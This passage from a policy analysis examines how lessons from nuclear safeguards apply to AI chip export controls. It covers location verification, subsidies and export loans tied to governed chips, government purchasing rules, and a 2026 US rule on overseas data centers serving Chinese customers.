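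Despite their titles, the two studies can be reconciled. Fuhrmann argues that technical knowledge can make a bomb easier to build, while Miller argues that dependence on imported fuel gives a country more to lose by building one. Neither study isolates the effect of safeguards, because neither compares supply that came with inspections to similar supply that came without them.

### What persuaded states to accept safeguards

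Case histories give more direct evidence. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear program. According to Miller, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan was then importing more than 80 percent of its energy.

Sweden had planned to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear power. By 1963, officials in its energy program had concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense. These reactors needed enriched uranium, which the United States supplied on the condition that it could be inspected. The United States kept the fuel cheap to draw countries toward this design. Sweden therefore accepted safeguards as part of a good commercial offer, much as a cloud company might accept location checks to get a better chip.

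But Miller's main examples of restraint, Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, were all allies or friends of the United States, and he calls them easy cases for his argument. In June 1975 South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, said his country would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. President Gerald Ford's promise to keep US troops and nuclear weapons in South Korea probably mattered at least as much as reactor loans, and BIS has nothing comparable to offer a cloud company.

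Pressure on supplies also failed in several important cases. India and Pakistan continued their programs, and the United States waived sanctions when it had other priorities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the nuclear exchange to AI but concedes that it did not stop North Korea. North Korea had no working civil nuclear industry to lose.

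### Fewer suppliers, but one outside the group

Belfield makes the strongest case that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three. All the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so these friendly governments could set the terms of supply.

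France's role in the 1970s shows the risk of relying on the small number of chip suppliers. There were few nuclear suppliers too, but one willing seller was enough to give South Korea an alternative and keep India's reactors running. Huawei is the equivalent seller for chips, and the United States can't win China over with missile technology. Belfield wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". "Decades" now looks doubtful given Huawei's roadmap, and a larger Huawei export business would weaken American leverage. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, describes a similar problem in nuclear trade, where the shrinking American industry has left the United States less able to enforce nonproliferation norms.

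### Chips are easier to count and easier to hide

Border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but they can't detect chips that way, as Ansari points out. A smuggler can also label a box of GPUs as ordinary computer parts. A chip that has left its data center is therefore harder to find than stolen plutonium.

Chips are easier to audit while they are where they should be. A large reprocessing plant handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, mostly in solutions and powders. If inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent, their margin of error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers. An inspector can also work from a sample, because a smuggler has to take many chips to be able to train a large model. If 500 of a data center's 10,000 chips are missing and the inspector checks 60 at random, the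 chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent.

If only 50 are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Sampling works well against large-scale diversion and poorly against a slow leak.

Inspection works only at sites that inspectors know about. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Factory records can't account for Huawei chips, though, unless China cooperates.

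### Fuel runs out, but chips keep working

Most power reactors need new fuel every one to two years, so a supplier can shut down a reactor it has already sold by stopping deliveries. This is why Taiwan's officials felt they had no choice. Chips consume only electricity, so an export ban stops a data center from adding chips but doesn't affect the ones it already has. Software updates are the closest equivalent to refueling, but old software usually keeps running without them.

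Belfield argues that buyers still depend on the supplier, because chips go out of date too quickly to be worth stockpiling. This is true of a company competing to build the best models, but much less so of a buyer with a fixed task, such as running an existing model for surveillance. The high price of H200 servers in China also suggests that old chips can stay useful for years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. The centrifuge is the better match because, like a chip, it keeps working after it is sold. But nuclear suppliers rarely sold centrifuges to countries without nuclear weapons, even under inspection, and instead sold the fuel that centrifuges make. The closest equivalent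 for AI would be for suppliers to keep the chips and rent out computing time, which they can cut off at once.

Sastry and colleagues add that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, have no good nuclear equivalent. A company can keep a copy of every model it trained even after it loses its chips, while a country that loses its fuel supply eventually loses the electricity it produced with that fuel.

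### Who inspects, and what the buyer can demand

In the nuclear system, governments control exports and the IAEA inspects. According to Belfield, the agency has 178 member countries, about 92 percent of the UN's membership, so a country that accepts its inspectors is not handing its records to a single rival. For chips, BIS both sets the conditions and decides who has met them. It is also part of a government that promotes American AI companies, so a foreign ministry may well object more to reporting to BIS than to an international body.

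Creating such a body would take a long time. The IAEA opened in 1957 but had no standard agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield would start with chip registries and random audits, then add security features to the chips, and only later withhold chips from countries that stay out. BIS could get some of the benefit sooner by letting an independent inspector confirm that chips are in place without passing on customer lists.

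The NPT also gives countries that accept safeguards a legal argument, since they can cite Article IV when a supplier turns them away. Governments such as Iran's have used this right to justify enrichment, which is a drawback for suppliers, but it makes accepting inspections less risky for recipients. Chip buyers have no such right. A company that prepared in early 2025 to verify its chips' location, hoping for a larger allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule, would have gained nothing because BIS dropped the rule. Even without a treaty, BIS could help buyers trust its offer by committing in each license to fixed terms for several years.

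### Applying full-scope safeguards to chips

Most chip proposals lack a full-scope condition like the one in the 1992 rule. Location checks on new Nvidia chips cover only what the supplier is selling now, much like the French position of 1975. A full-scope condition would require a buyer of new chips to open all its AI chips to inspection, including older and Chinese ones.

Suppose a company wants 10,000 chips and needs secrecy for the work on 1,000 of them. Monitoring would cost it $15,000 per chip on those 1,000 and nothing on the rest. As in the first section's example, a governed chip is worth $8,000 more than an ungoverned one before counting monitoring. If BIS checks only the chips it licenses, the company buys 9,000 governed chips and 1,000 ungoverned ones. The ungoverned chips cost it $8 million in lost performance (1,000 × $8,000) but save it $15 million in monitoring costs.

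Under a full-scope condition, the company can't combine governed and ungoverned chips. It can accept monitoring everywhere, at a cost of $15 million, or use only ungoverned chips and give up 10,000 × $8,000 = $80 million. It would accept monitoring, even though BIS has offered it nothing extra. The condition works because refusing to have its secret work monitored would also hurt the company's ordinary business, just as the threat to South Korea's power reactors pressed the country to give up its reprocessing plant.

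A dishonest company would try to buy the 1,000 chips secretly and declare only the other 9,000. To catch this, inspectors would need evidence from outside the declared sites, such as purchase records, power use or informants' reports. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when inspectors in Iraq, an NPT member, uncovered a large weapons program that routine safeguards had missed.

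## Subsidies and public computing time tied to governed chips

The United States drew Sweden toward inspected reactors partly by keeping enriched uranium cheap. A government could make governed chips cheaper too, by paying one of three recipients:

- the *designer*, such as Nvidia, through research grants for governance features;
- the *manufacturer*, such as TSMC, through help with building factories;
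- the *buyer*, through a discount, a cheap loan or free computing time.

Only money paid to the buyer directly changes the buyer's comparison, as part of *b*. Grants to designers and manufacturers affect it only through the price and supply of chips, and may reduce the buyer's bill very little. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $6,000 to make. A factory subsidy that cuts manufacturing costs by 10 percent saves $600 per chip, which would lower the price by only 2 percent if Nvidia passed on all of it, and during a shortage Nvidia has no reason to pass on any. A $50 million research grant spread over a million chips comes to $50 per chip.

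These grants do more for availability, because nobody can buy a tamper-resistant AI chip until somebody has designed one and a factory makes enough of them. A better design can also lower *c*, for instance by confirming which country a chip is in without revealing the building.

Governments could attach a governance condition to large programs they already run. Judging by their published terms, none of the main programs requires a governance feature today.

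### Research grants for designers

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes public funding for governance features on AI chips. It notes that commercial security features usually can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. It suggests channeling the money through the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research consortium; DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research; the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

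The Commerce Department canceled the consortium's award in 2025, along with other chip research awards. The cancellations totaled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had appropriated, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce is clearly willing to attach conditions to research money. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in research funding, but it asked for an equity stake as a condition of each award, according to Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026).

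The lost time matters because most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of development. They thought engineers could take less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that supervises an AI chip, and could then retrofit it to existing chips. A retrofit would be especially useful because it could turn some older ungoverned chips into governed ones.

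### Factory grants and the tax credit

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories and their suppliers. According to GAO, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies by July 2026 and had paid out $13.1 billion by April of that year.

The subsidies already come with security conditions, which NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. For ten years, a recipient may not build chip factories in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with few exceptions. It may expand an existing factory there by only 5 percent, or 10 percent if the factory makes older types of chip. It also may not share sensitive technology with certain foreign organizations. The Commerce Department can take back the whole award from a company that breaks these rules. None of the conditions covers the features of the company's chips.

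Requiring governance features as a condition of subsidies would work poorly for a chip manufacturer, because TSMC makes whatever Nvidia and AMD specify. If Commerce barred TSMC's subsidized Arizona factories from making ungoverned AI chips, a reluctant designer could move its order to Taiwan. Commerce could more easily require subsidized factories to record the identity and public key of every AI chip they make, which would give inspectors a list to check chips against.

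Such a condition might not last. In August 2025 the government converted Intel's funding into a 9.9 percent stake in the company. After that, Intel no longer had to meet the project milestones in its original award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

The chip investment tax credit is probably worth more to manufacturers than the grants. It covers 35 percent of qualifying spending on factories, so a company that spends $10 billion in qualifying costs receives $3.5 billion. The credit has no cap. Even at its earlier rate of 25 percent, it was likely to cost more than the grants and loans, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Trump Tax Bill to Boost Biden’s Chip Tax Credit to 30%* (2025). The Treasury can reclaim the credit if the company significantly expands chipmaking in a country of concern within ten years,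 under the Federal Register's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024).

Every company that meets the statute's terms gets the credit, so officials can't bargain over features one project at a time. Congress would have to write any condition on governance features into the statute, and it could do so when it considers extending the credit. The credit is open only to projects that start construction by the end of 2026, and two senators introduced a five-year extension on November 19 (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). The industry association SEMI also wants the credit to cover chip design (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). If Congress agreed, it could offer a higher rate for work on governance features, and the money would go to the companies that decide what a chip contains.

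In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that the credit should expire because it subsidizes data centers. If he is right about the subsidy, some of the credit's value reaches chip buyers. But they get it whichever chips they choose, so it gives them no reason to prefer governed ones.

### Free and subsidized computing time

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to AI computing. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). The resource has served about 900 research teams and educators, and NSF is spending $35 million over five years on an operations center, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). A related $100 million program will initially support ten regional hubs, according to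 *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

Companies supply some of the computing. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had agreed to provide one million hours on Nvidia H100s. That is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year, and the time is worth $2 million to $3 million at 2025 rental prices.

Researchers who receive public computing time don't choose between governed and ungoverned chips, because the provider owns the hardware. A governance condition would therefore have to target providers. In the United States it would achieve little, since a provider such as a university computing center in San Diego is an unlikely source of smuggled chips.

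The same is mostly true of European public supercomputers. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of its class should arrive in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Britain's largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. Researchers apply for time on these machines and generally pay nothing. JUPITER and Isambard-AI both use Hopper-generation chips, so inspectors could not rely on Nvidia's location software and would have to visit, which would be easy enough at a public laboratory.

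The European Union could still require governed chips in its next round of spending. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the hoped-for public money at over €10 billion, with perhaps €20 billion more from private investors. Only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, and the chips will still be American (Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Because the project is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign computing, location checks would probably be more acceptable if a European agency received the results.

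India's program seems the best fit for a location condition, which would apply to commercial data centers in a country that Burga lists as having a higher risk of diversion. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies had offered about 38,000 chips by late 2025, at an average of 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour, and the government covers up to 40 percent of the cost. India chose the suppliers on price and performance.

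The subsidy is also large. If the government pays 50 cents of a full price of $1.25 an hour, the subsidy comes to about $3,500 a year for a chip rented 80 percent of the time. The government could stop paying as soon as a chip stopped responding to location checks, whereas a faster export license rewards the buyer only once. However, India resisted full-scope nuclear safeguards for decades, and it would probably insist on running the checks itself.

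### Export loans

The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees other lenders' loans to them. Congress capped its total exposure at $135 billion and in 2019 set it a goal of using a fifth of that, $27 billion, to help American exporters compete with China in fields that include AI and semiconductors. President Trump's order creating the American AI Exports Program directs federal lenders to support the program's packages. EXIM's conditions cover matters such as American content and the borrower's ability to repay.

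Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, and EXIM finances 85 percent of the $300 million bill. If the company repays the loan in four equal yearly installments, at an interest rate two percentage points below a commercial loan's, it saves about $12.8 million, or nearly $1,300 per chip.

That is a modest inducement, but a loan gives the lender leverage for as long as the borrower owes money. EXIM could require location checks in the contract and demand early repayment if the chips stopped responding. That threat would weaken each year as the buyer paid down the debt. A shell company that meant to smuggle the chips would also have to pass a credit check.

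### Pilots in public services

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the most direct proposal to subsidize governed chips for buyers. It suggests that development banks, bilateral cooperation agreements or special funds pay for pilots in national health systems, agricultural advice services and education in poorer countries, where, according to the paper, the benefits would likely be most visible and the political downsides smallest. Regional bodies such as the African Union would check the chips, so that a health ministry would not have to report to Washington. The paper also argues for subsidized access to monitored clouds, to keep users from moving to providers that nobody oversees.

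The pilots would probably draw few buyers away from ungoverned chips. A health ministry with no AI chips is mostly choosing between governed chips and none, because it has little reason to buy smuggled ones. The pilots would be more useful for testing the checks and giving other governments evidence that nobody had misused the data. They would also help measure compliance costs, which the paper warns could push users toward ungoverned chips.

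### What a 5 percent subsidy buys

If a governance feature made a $30,000 chip 5 percent more expensive and a government covered the difference, the subsidy would be $1,500 per chip, or $150 million for 100,000 chips. At $40,000 per chip, the top of the range that Huang gave for Blackwell chips in 2024, the total would be $200 million.

Many of the buyers would have chosen governed chips anyway, and the government can't easily tell which. The cost of each *additional* governed chip is the subsidy divided by the share of chips whose buyers changed their minds:

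| Share that buyers would have chosen anyway | Money spent on those chips | Additional governed chips | Cost per additional chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 million | 50,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% | $120 million | 20,000 | $7,500 |
| 90% | $135 million | 10,000 | $15,000 |
| 95% | $142.5 million | 5,000 | $30,000 |
| 99% | $148.5 million | 1,000 | $150,000 |

At 95 percent, the government might as well buy the additional chips outright.

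The upper rows are probably too optimistic. In the first section's example, a buyer without an inducement accepts monitoring if they put its cost at $8,000 or less. A 5 percent higher price lowers that limit to $6,500, and the subsidy raises it back to $8,000. The subsidy therefore changes the choice only of buyers who put the cost of monitoring between $6,500 and $8,000.

The government would save money by asking buyers to bid the smallest subsidy they would accept, but the buyers with nothing to hide would bid lowest and win. Paying owners to trade in old ungoverned chips for governed ones would be better targeted, because each payment would take an ungoverned chip out of circulation. Owners would trade in their worst chips first, so the government would need to set a minimum total processing performance (TPP) for trade-ins.

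The total cost would be manageable for 100,000 chips but not for the whole market, since covering the same price difference on five million chips a year would cost $7.5 billion. Location checks may not need a subsidy, because Nvidia gives away its software for them. A price subsidy makes more sense for hardware that raises the cost of a chip, such as tamper-resistant enclosures, but designers have not yet put that hardware into ordinary AI chips.

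### Trade rules and Chinese subsidies

World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting goods or on using domestic goods instead of imports. An American discount for Malaysian buyers of American chips would risk breaking the ban on export subsidies. Export loans that follow the minimum terms agreed among wealthy countries are exempt, which makes an EXIM loan legally safer than a discount. A subsidy open to any chip that passes a published test, including Huawei's, would be easier to defend than one reserved for Nvidia and AMD.

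The legal risk is limited in practice because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, but trading partners can still retaliate. Global Trade Alert already classes all seven of the July research awards as "likely harmful" to foreign competitors. The US government has also complained about subsidies. Legis1, in an account of older types of chip, reports that the US Trade Representative found in December 2025 that China's semiconductor policies justified action under American trade law. It puts Chinese state funding at more than $150 billion.

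China can also outspend a small American program. Its third national chip fund has about $47.5 billion, more than the CHIPS Act's total funding for factories. Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger made this comparison in an article that Park describes. Most such funding goes to manufacturers.

Some Chinese support does reach buyers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. In the earlier price comparison, which assumed electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill would save the Chinese chip's owner about $2,600 over four years. The cost per unit of work would fall from $371 to $327, below the Western chip's $346. A subsidy of about $1,800 on the Western chip would make the two costs equal.

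Those discounts apply only to data centers in China, so they don't affect which chips a company in Malaysia or Brazil chooses. As long as Huawei can sell all its chips in China, cheap Chinese loans to foreign buyers would mostly shift chips from Chinese customers to foreign ones. Once Huawei has chips to spare, such loans could draw buyers away from governed chips, and EXIM would then need to match the terms.

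## Government purchasing and rules for cloud providers

A government can promote governed chips without subsidizing other buyers, either by buying only governed chips itself or by requiring cloud companies to use them. A purchasing rule is an inducement, because sellers can refuse the terms and give up the government's business. A cloud rule is a mandate for cloud companies but not for their customers, who can still take their work elsewhere.

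### How much of the market each one reaches

Governments own a small share of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled data on 500 AI systems and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities hold most of the rest. The data may overstate their share, because public laboratories usually announce their machines and companies often don't. One of the US government's largest orders, for the planned Solstice system at Argonne National Laboratory, is for 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If Nvidia makes five million data-center chips a year, that order is 2 percent of its annual output.

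Cloud companies buy far more AI chips than governments do. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that large cloud providers brought in about half of its data-center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper-generation chips, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Synergy Research Group estimated that the same three companies received more than 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. These figures are a year or more old, and Omdia's leave out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A rule written only for Nvidia's products would not cover those chips either.

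### What earlier purchasing rules changed

Since the 1990s, US agencies have had to protect sensitive data with *validated cryptographic modules*. A module is the hardware or software that does a product's encryption, and an accredited laboratory tests it against a federal standard called FIPS 140. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Laboratories found security flaws in 80 of the first 164 modules that companies submitted, and the companies then fixed them.

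This rule had a large effect outside government. Microsoft, Apple and Red Hat obtained validation for modules in their ordinary operating systems, so private customers received the tested encryption too. But validation often takes more than a year, which can leave agencies running old versions. The program also helped spread a bad random number generator, which the National Security Agency had promoted and NIST approved in 2006. Several companies built it into validated products. Researchers soon showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a way to predict its output, and NIST withdrew it in 2014. A foreign buyer could reasonably cite this episode as a reason to distrust a security feature that an American official recommends for AI chips.

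In 2007 the Defense Department began requiring a *trusted platform module* (TPM) in new computers where one was available. A TPM is a small security chip that stores keys and can attest to the software a computer has started. The department bought too few computers to move the market by volume. It had about 4 million Windows computers in 2016. If it had as many in 2007 and replaced a quarter of them each year, it bought about a million that year, or 0.4 percent of the roughly 270 million PCs sold worldwide.

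Manufacturers were already putting TPMs in many business laptops, and the part cost a few dollars at most, so the military's rule probably sped up adoption. Microsoft did more to spread TPMs in the mass market by requiring them in most new Windows 10 computers from 2016 and then for Windows 11. For years, many owners left their TPMs switched off. China restricted foreign TPMs and promoted a domestic equivalent. A purchasing rule for AI chips could similarly put a location feature into every chip without getting foreign owners to turn it on.

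The ban on Chinese telecom equipment, in section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, went further than either of these. From August 2019, agencies could not buy certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. From August 2020, agencies also could not sign contracts with companies that used the equipment in any important system, even if the companies used it only for work unrelated to the government. This resembles full-scope safeguards, since a contractor had to remove the equipment from all its important systems to keep its federal business. The government estimated that this would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year.

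The ban changed what federal contractors used, but it had much less effect elsewhere. Many rural phone companies with no federal contracts kept their Huawei equipment until Congress offered to pay for its replacement. Congress provided $1.9 billion at first and added about $3 billion in December 2024. Huawei also remained the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with about 30 percent of the market.

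### Whether a purchasing rule for AI chips would spread

When a government requires a feature, sellers give it to all their customers if making one version is cheaper than making two, as it was with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). This isn't true of every product. For example, Amazon met US agencies' requirements partly by opening GovCloud, a separate set of data centers, in 2011, and its other customers kept the ordinary service.

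Location verification could easily become a feature that only government customers use, as happened with GovCloud. Nvidia's recent chips already support it, so government orders would not add any hardware, and Nvidia can turn the software on for a government customer and leave it off for everyone else. A purchasing rule would do more for features that chips still lack, such as tamper-resistant enclosures, because a guaranteed order of 100,000 chips could pay for the design work.

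The government could also copy the telecom ban and refuse to deal with any company that owns ungoverned AI chips. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 chips and could make $20 million in profit from a government contract that uses 1,000 of them. If the government requires governed chips only for its own work, the incentive is $20,000 per chip for those 1,000 and nothing for the other 9,000. If it requires them throughout the company, the same profit comes to $2,000 per chip across all 10,000. An extra $2,000 per chip could sway a company that was nearly willing to accept monitoring, but not the buyer in the first section who needed $7,000.

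The largest cloud companies would lose little by giving up government work. The Defense Department's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion over about five and a half years, split among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so an equal share would be around $400 million a year. Amazon's cloud business had $108 billion in revenue in 2024. Federal agencies have other cloud contracts, but a large cloud company would still give up government work before it gave up a big group of private customers. If a government wants to change how these companies run all their chips, it will probably have to regulate them.

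### The control on data centers with Chinese customers

The United States began to regulate part of the cloud business on November 19, 2026, in the same document that set the license requirement for five countries. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia over the internet.

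BIS has narrowed that advice. The new requirement still applies to the movement of chips, not to the rental itself. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or the arms-embargoed group, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking who the data center's customers are.

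"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. In H100s, at a TPP of about 15,800 each, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

For the newer B200 it is about 333 chips, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The clusters that train leading models are far larger.

BIS adds up the computing power at *linked data centers*, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one system over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok, the sites provide 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, each below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the chips need a license. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing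 that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

The control still applies after chips are sold. If a data center starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold a year after it opens, its owner or operator needs a license, even if someone else exported the chips. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them, because the rule covers servers with any amount of American content.

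Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that any that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a growing neocloud but weak for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

Chip exporters and data centers also have to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The quality of these checks will depend on company registries, which often name only the immediate shareholder.

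BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos for social media users or products for shoppers. Chinese internet companies use a lot of computing for this, so the exemption may preserve a good deal of rental business. It also makes enforcement harder, because a cluster that recommends videos during the day could train a language model at night, and the customer's name and the chips' location would be the same in both cases.

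### What would turn it into a rule about hardware

The November control regulates who rents computing power, not which chips provide it. Like the five-country requirement, it gives no credit for location checks, so a data center that passes a check every hour still needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba for training.

BIS could require governed chips without rewriting the rule. Because it decides each application separately, it could approve a data center's Chinese customers only on condition that the operator installs governed chips for them. That would reach just the data centers that apply. To cover every overseas cloud, BIS would have to amend the rule so that:

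- it applies to all large data centers, whoever their customers are;
- it states which features count, how accurate they must be and how often the chips must respond;
- owners of older chips, such as the H200, can use inspections instead;
- it names the organization that receives the data.

Winning political support for a hardware requirement may be harder than drafting it. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), so supporters might have to persuade those offices as well as BIS.

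Location checks would also do little for the rule's main purpose, because they cannot identify a renter. The most useful addition would be a chip that counts the operations it performs for each customer account and signs the total. Inspectors could then catch an operator that reported 700 chips' worth of Chinese use when the true amount was 3,000. But the operator decides which customer belongs to which account, so the chip could not detect a Chinese company renting through a front in Jakarta. These meters also still need research. Even if every chip were governed, cloud companies would still have to check their customers through paperwork.

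### Reaching many users through a few companies

A rule for cloud providers needs the cooperation of far fewer organizations than a rule for their users. A government that regulated only Amazon, Microsoft and Google would reach most of the world's cloud spending. All three have legal departments and American headquarters, and could lose a great deal by not complying.

A general mandate also removes a competitive problem. A cloud company that adopts monitoring alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. This lost business may be the largest part of the company's *c* in the buyer's comparison. Suppose monitoring would drive away 5 percent of its customers if rivals stayed unmonitored, but only 1 percent if all American clouds adopted it. The mandate would then eliminate four-fifths of the loss. This is one reason a company might lobby against monitoring but still prefer a rule for everyone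 to Nvidia's separate terms for foreign neoclouds.

However, the three largest companies are unlikely to be major sources of smuggled chips. Most of the risk is with smaller operators, which are more numerous and harder to supervise. On November 24, BIS blacklisted the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over the risk that they would divert chips. In response, Malaysia's government told data centers not to host or serve any of them (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). BIS has no police powers in Johor, so this kind of local help matters.

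### Where the customers can go

A customer who wants to avoid an American cloud rule can rent from a cloud that runs on Chinese chips, where a location feature on Nvidia's chips has no effect. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules. That warning may deter companies with American investors or suppliers, but it will not deter a Chinese company that has already lost access to Nvidia. For now, the shortage of Huawei chips is a more practical obstacle.

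A rule for cloud providers also doesn't cover companies that run their own chips and rent none of them out, such as some oil companies and AI developers. The November rule leaves a smaller gap than a general cloud mandate would, because Chinese-owned companies already needed a license to buy advanced chips for their own overseas sites.

A third gap is inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centers there and use them from abroad. The license requirement covers exports and later transfers overseas, so it doesn't apply to a chip that stays in Texas. The US government may worry less about such a data center than about one in Malaysia, because American investigators can get a warrant to search it, but it gives the Chinese user the same computing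 power.

Finally, users can stay below the threshold and still do serious work with 759 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 759 H100s could supply that in about five months. V3 is far behind today's best models, but it was one of the strongest open models of its time.

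A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected clouds. It would have trouble training one large model that way, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites to make this possible could turn them into linked data centers. But it could use all 7,000 chips to answer users' questions, because each site can do that alone, and no single operator would see the total. A shared register of large customers would reveal these split rentals, but it would require showing BIS or somebody else the customer lists of every participating cloud.

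### The industry's objections

Cloud companies and their suppliers mostly object to the business they will lose. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the license list, that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans.

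Malaysia is especially exposed. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A former manager of a data center project there told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

These figures are weak evidence of what the data-center control will cost. The $12.58 billion combines delays with cancellations, and some of it may come from the five-country license requirement. The estimate of one-half comes from one unnamed person. He also said that operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they need to lock in its price, so part of the signed capacity may never have had a real customer.

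Supporters of the rule can reply that it is meant to drive away Chinese tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the government wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. If Chinese companies rented the chips because they could not import them, part of the rental revenue was payment for avoiding export controls.

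How much an operator loses depends mainly on whether it can replace the customers it loses. A neocloud that rents out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, 80 percent of the time, earns about $210 million a year. Employing ten people to check customers, at $200,000 each, would cost $2 million a year, or about 1 percent of revenue. If Chinese companies rent 30 percent of the capacity and nobody replaces them, the neocloud loses $63 million a year. If it finds new tenants at a 20 percent discount, it loses about $13 million. With AI computing in short supply, the smaller loss seems more likely for a working data center near good network connections. A half-built site whose lender was counting on one Chinese tenant is in a much worse position.

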